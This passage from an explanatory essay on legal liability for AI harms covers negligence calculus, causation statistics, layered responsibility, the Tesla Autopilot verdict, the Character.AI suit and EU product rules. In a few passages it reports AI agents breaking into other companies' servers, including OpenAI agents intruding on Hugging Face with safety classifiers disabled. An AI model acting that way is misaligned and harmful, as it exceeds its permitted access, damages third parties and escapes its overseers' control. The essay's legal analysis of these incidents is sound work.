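| Design defect | The tool was less safe than people may expect, or a reasonable alternative was safer, and this caused the injury | How it performs beside the alternative, and how the alternative would have rated her |
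| Vicarious liability | An employee wronged her while doing the job | What the employee knew, or should have known, about the tool |
| Strict liability | Using the tool caused the injury | That the rating led to the three-hour wait |

Lawyers often call product liability strict because a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that this makes the manufacturer's account of how it chose its design irrelevant. But the patient still has to show that the design was defective and that the defect hurt her. Strict liability in the full sense would not require her to prove this. Courts mostly reserve it for a few dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals, and using software is not one of them.

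That short list may have to change for AI agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot stop agents from harming third parties. Under negligence, if a careful owner's agent breaks into a company's servers, the company bears the loss. Strict liability would move the loss to the owner, who profits from the agent and can insure against the harm it causes.

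### How much care is enough

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave his barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reduced the question to three quantities: the cost of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

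Suppose a developer could isolate its test machines from the internet for $50,000. Without isolation, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model under test will break into another company's systems and cause a loss of $100 million. Then

P × L = 1/1,000 × $100,000,000 = $100,000

Isolation costs half of the expected loss it prevents, so the developer owes this precaution to others. The developer would owe it at any probability of harm above 1 in 2,000. If isolation removed only 40% of the danger, it would be worth $40,000, which is less than it costs, and by this measure the developer could decline to pay for it.

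This calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works. The probability can come from tests and past incidents, and the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 raised the figure that any developer running similar exercises ought to use. The estimate can also be quite rough. If one expert puts the risk at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 1,500, the expected loss is $200,000 or about $67,000, and the developer should have paid in either case.

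The formula is less helpful when that kind of accident has never happened or when the loss is a life. Hand later acknowledged that such things can seldom be measured, and juries usually hear only that people must take reasonable care. A court also has to use the probability that the developer could have estimated before the accident, which is easy to forget afterward.

### Whether better care would have changed the result

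In a negligence claim, the patient must prove both that the supplier was careless and that she would not have been injured if it had been careful. She can sometimes use statistics to prove the second point, even though nobody can explain her rating.

Say that the supplier should have trained the tool on more women. Of 1,000 women who have heart attacks without chest pain, the tool it sold misses 100, while a properly trained tool would have missed 40. If the better tool would have caught every case that the actual one caught, then careless training accounts for 60 of the 100 missed cases. The chance that it accounts for this patient's is

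(100 − 40) / 100 = 60%

Civil courts in England and the United States require proof that something is more likely than not, so 60% could be enough. But if the tool had missed only 70 of the 1,000, the figure would be 30 out of 70, or 43%. She and every other woman in her position would lose, although the supplier's carelessness had injured 30 of them. Courts have had the same difficulty deciding whether a chemical caused someone's cancer, and American judges have often looked for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

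An expert may be able to offer better evidence than an average by testing the patient's own case. If the supplier retrains the tool on data from more women and the new version rates her as urgent, that is evidence about her in particular. One such result isn't conclusive, because two training runs can produce slightly different models, but the same result across several runs would be persuasive. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that reruns with one factor changed can provide most of the explanations the law requires without revealing the supplier's secrets.

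Fernández Llorca and colleagues use imaginary accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots to argue that an expert could struggle to prove fault or a defect even with the defendant's documents, training data and logs. The expert also can't rerun the system if nobody kept the version that caused the harm. If the company should have kept it, a court can sometimes assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company.

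### Responsibility at each layer

When several companies have contributed to a system, a court needs a way to decide whose choices matter. Martin Hilbert, who studies communication and computational social science, proposes one in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, October 2026). He starts by noting that machine learning cannot begin until somebody has chosen what the system should optimise. People then make choices at every later stage, so the chain of human decisions behind an output may weaken but never breaks.

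| Layer | Who acts | A choice in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investor or developer | Rewarding the tool for matching past nurses' ratings |
| 1. Training | Developer | Using records from too few women |
| 2. Deployment | The company or hospital that offers the system | Switching the tool on for patients without chest pain |
| 3. Use | User | Typing symptoms in shorthand |
| 4. Continuing care | User or operator | Failing to review the cases the tool missed |

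At each layer, Hilbert would have the court ask whether the choice belonged to this party, whether it caused a harm the party could have foreseen, and how large the party's share of responsibility is. The more specifically someone intended an output, the more responsible she is for it. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die doesn't choose which number comes up, but it does choose the number of sides and how they are weighted. If rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer should redesign the die or warn the buyer.

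Hilbert acknowledges that if a chatbot on a health service gives someone dangerous advice, the victim can't trace it to a particular setting in a model with billions of parameters. He proposes a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true until the other side disproves it. Once a system has caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume that the system was defective. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the test results, which seems right. A company could also lose because it can't explain its own model, so the presumption gives developers a reason to keep good records.

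For cases where even this would be too slow or uncertain, he points to funds that pay without assigning fault. The United States, for example, taxes every dose of vaccine to finance a fund that compensates people for injuries. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

### Whether a traceable choice makes a harm foreseeable

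An engineer chose the triage tool's objective, but she may not have been able to foresee that it would miss a heart attack in a woman with an aching jaw. Hilbert replies that nobody needs to have foreseen the specific output, as long as harms of that category were a foreseeable risk of the system.

It is difficult to decide how broadly to define the category of harm. Everyone who built or bought the tool could have foreseen that it would rate some sick patients too low, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen that it would misread the letter N when a nurse used it to mean nausea. If a court defines the category broadly enough, every harm is foreseeable, and negligence becomes strict liability in effect.

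Long before AI, judges had to decide how much of an accident a defendant must have been able to foresee to be liable for it. In 1961 the Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, heard a case about a ship that had leaked oil into Sydney Harbour. Welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The court held that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire damage because it could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf but had no reason to know that the oil would burn on water. Two years later, the House of Lords heard the case of a boy who had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion. He won because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

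Hilbert also relies on a 1968 American case in which a drunken sailor, returning to his ship, opened valves that flooded a dry dock. The court made the government pay because damage by crew members was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there. But the government was liable as the sailor's employer, whether or not it had been careless, so the idea of a characteristic risk is a better basis for compensation than for blame.

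The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test case. Staff had disabled the model's safety classifiers to measure its full abilities, and had given it the goal of scoring well. Investigators later recovered roughly 17,600 actions that it took over four and a half days. The human choices are easy to trace, but to call them negligent, a court would want to know what OpenAI had seen earlier models do in tests, and how much it would have cost to isolate this one properly. Hilbert's layers help identify which people to question and which documents to demand. Showing that the harm was foreseeable requires separate evidence, such as old test results or complaints. Hilbert discloses that he has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

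### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

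In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports. The victims' losses came to about $129 million, and Tesla owed 33% of that, nearly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. McGee had already settled with the victims. If he had been injured and sued Tesla himself, he would have received nothing in most states because he was more at fault than the company.

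According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, two theories of how Tesla had designed Autopilot badly went to the jury. The first was that drivers could use it on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual restricted its steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee was able to switch it on while driving on a two-lane county road. The second was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. A driver who ignored the warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until he put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on that last trip, and Tesla had recorded them.

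A jury can judge both theories without knowing how Autopilot's software interprets a camera image. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) notes that Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and that the car reported no cause. The reason for the shutoff remained unknown in the case.

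The hard causal question for the jurors was whether a longer lockout, or a car that refused to steer itself on that road, would have kept McGee looking ahead. No advance in interpretability could have answered it, because it was a question about McGee. The victims' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. McGee told the police that he had been looking down. He later testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs, but also that he had expected the car to avoid a parked vehicle.

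### The missing crash data

The car's cameras had recorded what it detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car uploaded this "collision snapshot" to Tesla moments after the impact and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla maintained throughout the exchange of evidence that it had never received the complete file. In an April 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida said that Tesla had it.

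The victims' lawyers had been preparing for trial without the data. In 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the snapshot in a copy of the memory. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy". The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she made the company pay what the victims had spent on recovering it.

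Both sides used the data. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 91 feet a second, so the vehicle was 1.9 seconds away and the pedestrian 1.3. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time if he had been watching, and he agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds. The victims' lawyers argued that the car detected the danger but gave no warning. A warning less than two seconds before impact might not have helped a man whose head was down. The figures therefore better support the complaints about where Autopilot worked and how it monitored drivers, since safeguards there could have acted much earlier.

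Without the hacker, the jury might never have seen what the car detected. He says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. If the court will not reverse the verdict, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Electrek also writes that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla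 for "willful" violations in October 2025, but its earlier report attributes that finding to another judge in another lawsuit.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) disputes the verdict on the car's design. The victims said that the car should have had limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to check that the driver was attentive, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber replies that Florida law judges a 2019 car by the knowledge of 2019, when these features were not customary. It adds that cars that brake for objects beside the road would stop for hazards that aren't there and might be hit from behind.

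The point about braking is fair, but it doesn't apply to the other two features, which Cadillac had been selling since 2017 in a system called Super Cruise. Common practice in an industry is also weak evidence of what is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that tugboat owners were at fault for not carrying working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. He was applying negligence law rather than Florida's product liability law, but the reasoning suits a new technology, because the first companies to sell it would otherwise set their own standard.

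### Companies that answer for what their systems write

When an AI system's false statement harms someone, a court may hardly need to examine the system. In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as Google's own, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that view, a judge compares the summary with the facts without asking why the model produced it.

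Schneier, a security expert, estimates that Google publishes 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The real number is lower because not every search produces a summary. But he is right that the ruling could be very expensive for Google if it stands.

Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused. In 2024, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay. Schneier would hold all companies responsible for their AI agents, as they are for their staff.

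The comparison with staff works well for promises but less well for injuries. In negligence cases, an employer pays for an employee's actions only if the employee was careless, and a program can't be careless in the ordinary sense. A court could instead compare the output with what a competent person would have done. If a competent nurse would not have rated the woman's case as low urgency, the hospital would pay. The court could apply this rule without knowing how the model works, but it would be comparing a tool that may make fewer mistakes than nurses do with a nurse who made none on that occasion.

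American courts have not gone that far. The 2024 decision in *Mobley v. Workday* only let the case proceed, on the theory that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, could be acting as an agent of the employers who use it. Hilbert writes that a company using AI to screen applicants "was held liable" in the case, but the decision did not find Workday liable.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

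Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on the service Character.AI. She sued the company that runs the service, and also Google, which she said had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The company replied that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. Whether the company should have checked users' ages is a design question, and a jury can answer it by examining the company's own decisions.

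In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. Conversation logs could have shown jurors what the chatbot wrote, but they would still have had to judge how those words affected a particular child, which no examination of the model's internals could have established. A settlement can compensate a family, but no court determines who was to blame. This one also left only the judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed, which other courts don't have to follow.

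Congress could settle whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue the developers over defective design or missing warnings.

### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes each of these easier to prove when the manufacturer has the information.

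If the triage patient sued the supplier of a new tool in a European court, the case might go like this:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the record of the low rating and a cardiologist's report.
2. The court orders the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on patients without chest pain. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the supplier to present the material in a form that people can understand.
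3. If the supplier does not comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It does the same if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
4. If she shows that the tool was defective and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

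The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the directive's preamble, a person suing over an AI system does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. She can therefore win without anyone understanding the model if the supplier cannot rebut the evidence.

How much the last step helps will vary by country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so claimants there benefit if they only have to show that it is likely. Irish judges already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the step may change little in Ireland.

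The revised directive applies mainly to manufacturers, so national law still governs a claim that the hospital trained its nurses badly. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to ease claims of fault involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so Maria could not use it to claim for a loan that a lender wrongly refused. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. Disputes over opaque models may centre on this defence. A supplier should not succeed with it merely because it could not read the model's parameters, since a simple test on the right patients might have exposed the fault.

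### Trusting the computer

English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours the system's owner. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it had become hard to meet as computers grew more common and complex.

The Post Office's Horizon scandal showed the harm the presumption could do. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. The system sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff of offences such as theft and false accounting. One, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. The defendants had to cast doubt on a system whose records they could not see, while Fujitsu kept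 a log of known errors. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

Horizon was conventional software, and its own engineers could understand its faults. The convictions resulted from a failure to disclose records and a rule that made the defendants prove something only the other side could know. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming that rule.

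The presumption suits machine learning even less, because a system can work as designed and still be wrong about a particular person. The useful evidence is how often the system errs in cases like the one before the court.

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require evidence of that kind in American federal courts when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness. The judge would have to apply the existing Rule 702 test for expert opinions, asking whether the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Because of the remaining steps, the rule cannot take effect before December 2027.

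A party could avoid the proposed Rule 707 by calling an expert who relies on the program without knowing much about it. The judge would then have to assess that expert's testimony under Rule 702. Where Rule 707 did apply, a party offering a face-recognition match from a blurred photograph would need evidence of how the program performs on blurred photographs, not just a vendor's accuracy figure for passport pictures.
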